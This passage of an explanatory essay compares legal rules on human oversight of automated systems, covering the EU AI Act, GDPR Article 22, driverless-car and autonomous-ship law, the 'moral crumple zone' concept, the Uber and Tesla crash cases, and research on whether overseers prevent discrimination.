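The EU's AI Act applies its supervision rules to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Software that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while the retailer's refund agent probably would not. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

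The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14* text. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, so the provider has to build in the necessary controls, tell the deployer which measures to take, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
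- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Most of these abilities correspond to the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require. The one about automation bias is the weakest, because people can know about a danger and still not resist it. Participants in Dissanayake's experiment, for example, missed most of the silent defects despite a warning about the supplied checks.

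The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's governance rules.

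Neither article requires the overseer to be someone other than the user, and neither mentions conflicts of interest. A recruiter eager to fill a vacancy may therefore oversee the software that ranks the candidates. If the oversight is inadequate, the authorities can fine the provider or the deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act sets no fine for an employee who oversees the system badly.

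The Act is stricter about *remote biometric identification*, which typically means comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

A double check helps less when both people make the same mistakes. Verifying separately should make shared mistakes less common, but both people will usually be comparing the same two photographs.

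The two people may come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person operating the system, according to the Act's explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the most important uses of the technology, so the second check may be missing where a false match could lead to an arrest.

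None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus is in force. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as safety components. The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied to AI systems generally. Organisations must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough about it.

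### The person who only clicks "approve"

The GDPR, an older EU law that protects personal data, already applies. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Even when an exception applies, the organisation needs safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention.

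Suppose a bank's software proposes to refuse a loan, and a clerk approves the refusal with a click, without reading the file. The refusal needs her approval, so she is in the loop. Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 concerns only whether a person was present in the decision chain, which a perfunctory click can satisfy. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which she does not provide because she approves the refusal without reading the file.

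Regulators read Article 22 more strictly. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation can't escape the article by "fabricating human involvement". A person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. On this reading, the clerk fails both requirements. FPF (2022) also found case law in which processing counted as solely automated despite some human involvement.

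The two laws differ more clearly when a good supervisor can override the system. If the bank sends refusals by default while a trained person watches and can stop them, it may satisfy the AI Act. But a refusal that nobody examined still looks like a solely automated decision under the GDPR, so the bank would need one of the three exceptions.

| Arrangement at the bank | GDPR Article 22, by its wording | GDPR Article 22, under the guidelines | AI Act oversight rules |
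|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves every refusal unread | Not solely automated | Solely automated | Fails |
| Refusals go out unless a trained supervisor overrides them | Solely automated | Solely automated | Can satisfy |
| A loan officer weighs the software's score with other evidence | Not solely automated | Not solely automated | Can satisfy, if someone also monitors the system |

A company can't always solve the problem by adding a person at the end of the process. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, which concerned a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender's decision depends heavily on it. A bank employee who formally makes the final decision may therefore come too late to change how the law treats the score.

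The AEPD recommends examining whether the supervisor has the authority, training, independence, information and time to change a decision. Someone who has to review 100 reports of 100 pages in a day would need to read 21 pages a minute. The regulator also considers whether the organisation limits how many decisions an employee may dispute, or penalises employees for disputing them. Such limits and penalties affect the supervisor's incentives, which Articles 14 and 26 do not cover.

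Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the European Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the proposal to restructure the article. That draft was still under negotiation.

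### A supervisor for cars without a driver

According to a Bundestag document on Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars, autonomous driving functions are distinctive because they have no driver. The law instead requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch off the driving function from outside the car and approve certain manoeuvres.

Dix, Helmert and colleagues (2021) give the example of roadworks that block a lane, so that cars can pass only by crossing a solid line. The car can't decide to do this by itself. It stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. Even if the supervisor approves, the car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger someone. Unusual manoeuvres therefore need the supervisor's approval, and the supervisor can override the car during the rest of the trip.

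The technical supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously. The car has to signal when it needs help, and if it can't continue safely, it enters what German law calls a *minimal-risk condition*. The Bundestag text defines this as coming to a standstill in the safest possible place, either automatically or at the supervisor's instigation. This avoids long periods of monitoring, which people do badly, but it relies on the car to detect its own problems.

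Most of the responsibility falls on the car's keeper, usually the company that runs it. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observe that a private person could hardly fulfil the keeper's duties. The keeper is liable for injuries whether or not anyone was at fault, and must buy insurance that also covers the technical supervisor. A careless supervisor can still be liable, but the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness to get compensation from the keeper.

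When somebody is at the wheel, by contrast, whoever activates a highly or fully automated function still counts as the driver, even while the car steers, under the rule in Haufe's *§§ 1*. That driver may look away under certain conditions, but with ordinary driver assistance a court can still treat turning away from the road as negligence, as another Bundestag document explains.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. If the car needs someone on board who can take over, that person is the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge doesn't have to watch the road and is immune from prosecution for most offences related to how it drives. The immunity ends if the car issues a proper request to take over and the user-in-charge doesn't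 respond in time.

On journeys without a user-in-charge, a *licensed operator* must oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as breakdowns. The operator is normally a company, so the Act lets the company and the licence conditions determine how many people watch how many cars. After a crash, the insurer pays the victim first under an earlier British law and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

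Like any other driver, the British user-in-charge wants to arrive, which can conflict with supervising the car, but the law no longer treats this person as its supervisor. That seems better than expecting a passenger to monitor a system that is supposed to drive itself. But taking over is still as hard as it is for any driver under conditional automation.

### A ship's master who may be on land

For centuries, ships have had a master with overall authority, and the new international code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships keeps that role. The IMO, the UN agency for shipping, adopted the code in May 2026, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from an office on land. But if anyone is on board, the master should be too, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with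 the adoption of first ever MASS Code*.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but countries don't have to follow it yet. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032. The current code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026).

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) sets out the rules for remote operations centres. A centre should have a certificate and a document setting out its minimum staff for each ship it operates. If it operates several ships, the authorities should also approve a plan for sharing the watch among the ships. Adding even a second ship may require reviewing the assumptions behind the original approval. This is a sensible way to regulate fan-out, because a fixed ratio would ignore how often the ships need help and whether they are likely to need it at the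 same time.

Each ship should also have predefined *fallback states*. If the ship leaves the conditions in which it can operate safely, it should enter one of these without endangering people, other ships or the environment. Designers must consider this case by case, since a ship that stops in a busy channel may cause a collision.

The IMO MASS Code doesn't settle who is liable for a collision. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* notes that the code covers responsibility for running the ship, not civil or criminal liability. gCaptain lists the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators and liability for autonomous decisions among the unresolved issues identified in the preparatory review. A master could therefore be responsible for a ship under the code while a court holds the owner or the software company liable for the collision.

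| Rules | Who watches | Who can stop the machine | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, driverless car | The technical supervisor responds to signals, without watching continuously | The technical supervisor, or the car itself | The keeper, through insurance; a careless supervisor may also be liable |
| Britain, with a user-in-charge | The car monitors the road, and the user must be ready to take over | The user, by taking over | The insurer pays first; the authorised company answers to the regulator |
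| Britain, without a user-in-charge | The licensed operator | The operator or the car, depending on the system | The insurer pays first; the authorised company and the operator answer to the regulator |
| IMO code for ships | Staff on board or in a remote centre | The master or the staff with control, as the operating plan specifies | The master is responsible for operations; other laws determine liability |

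### The moral crumple zone

A law can hold someone responsible for an accident without giving them enough control to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technical system and the organisation behind it.

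Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and didn't recognise that the aircraft had stalled. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them would leave out the sensors, the training and the way the automation handed the aircraft back.

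Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents could end up in the same position. They criticize OpenAI's assurance to users of ChatGPT's agent mode that "you're always in control", because a stop button alone gives a user little control. They want organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. They also want access to records and an independent review after an incident. Without the records, a user who is blamed may be unable to show that the mistake began elsewhere.

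The idea is easy to overuse, since anyone caught making a mistake can blame the system around them. It applies only if a person receives more blame than their knowledge and power to act justify. It also matters whether others who could have prevented the harm escape responsibility.

### The Uber operator and the Tesla driver

Rafaela Vasquez was the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

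Uber designed the braking delay, removed the second operator and supervised the remaining one poorly, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. She did have meaningful control of the car, since she could see the road and brake, but she was looking at a phone instead of doing her one main duty. She was probably still a moral crumple zone in part, because her conviction covered her own failure but none of the company decisions that made it likely and dangerous. Convicting an attentive operator for reacting too slowly would be a much clearer example.

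Uber also settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, for an undisclosed sum. The company therefore faced some consequences, but nobody outside the settlement can compare what it paid with the harm.

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided the blame more openly. In 2019 a man was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The Tesla ran past the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked vehicle.

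Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had allowed Autopilot to operate on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. The driver had already settled with the victims. Tesla said it would appeal.

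The driver had more control than Tesla at the moment of the crash, and the jury gave him more of the blame. It also considered decisions Tesla had made long before. The verdict would contradict Elish's concept if the concept meant that the nearest person always absorbs the blame, though one jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts.

The outcomes differed in large part because one case was criminal and the other civil. The criminal court had to decide what to do about the one person charged, while the civil jury could divide the fault in percentages. A country that relies mainly on prosecuting operators will therefore tend to create more moral crumple zones than one where victims can also sue the company. Britain's immunity for users-in-charge is another remedy, but it would not have protected Vasquez. It covers only cars the government has authorised to drive themselves, and hers was still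 a test car that relied on her to watch.

### Can a human overseer make a bad system acceptable?

Elish focused on blame after an accident. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm much earlier, when an agency is deciding whether to use a system.

Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Such policies assume that people can recognise bad advice and override it. Green cites evidence that they often can't, and that they may also override good advice. The required overseer therefore offers little protection but makes the system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

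Green would make the agency show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate at all and that its proposed form of oversight works, with evidence for the latter. The public would get to review this justification before the agency could go ahead. This shifts the burden of proof from the overseer to the organisation, much as EASA expects manufacturers to prove that an airliner can do without its second pilot.

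Green's argument is strongest against rules that only require someone to be present, and weaker against specific arrangements that researchers have tested, such as the one in the Swedish screening trial. The AI Act falls in between, because it requires effective oversight but leaves open how an authority should measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that an overseer has completed training and has a stop button, but only an experiment with known errors could show how many the overseer catches. Green's objection is a reason for authorities to insist on such an experiment where the stakes are high.

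Critics can reply that removing the person would leave nobody to hear complaints. A woman who loses a benefit because a database lists the wrong income needs someone who can look at her payslips and change the decision. The GDPR therefore gives people the right, for some automated decisions, to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result.

This is a good reason to keep a person somewhere in the organisation, but it doesn't require anyone to approve every case. An appeals officer may be better placed than a routine overseer, because the officer knows which case somebody believes is wrong and gets information from the applicant that didn't come from the system. But appeals only help people who learn of the decision, understand it and have the energy to fight it, so they can't replace other checks. The AI Act addresses the first condition by requiring deployers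 to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them.

### The Commission's experiment on discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants used a discriminatory system, while others used one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

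Participants were equally likely to follow the recommendations of the fair system and the discriminatory one, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had some influence. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and it emerged that they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

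These results support Green's claim that having an overseer can give false reassurance. Clearer instructions might have changed what participants did, so the results don't show that oversight must fail. Participants also had biases of their own, so the results don't favour leaving such decisions to people alone. The fair system helped more than being able to overrule an unfair one.

Discrimination, like the pattern in the research leader's declined meetings, is hard to notice one decision at a time. Suppose software recommends 50% of male applicants and 40% of equally qualified female applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically, someone would have to compare about 390 men with 390 women. At five applications a day, a recruiter would need more than seven months to see that many, and would have to keep count. An override button lets the recruiter change a single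 rejection, but the employer has to collect and compare the results to find out whether the software treats women differently.
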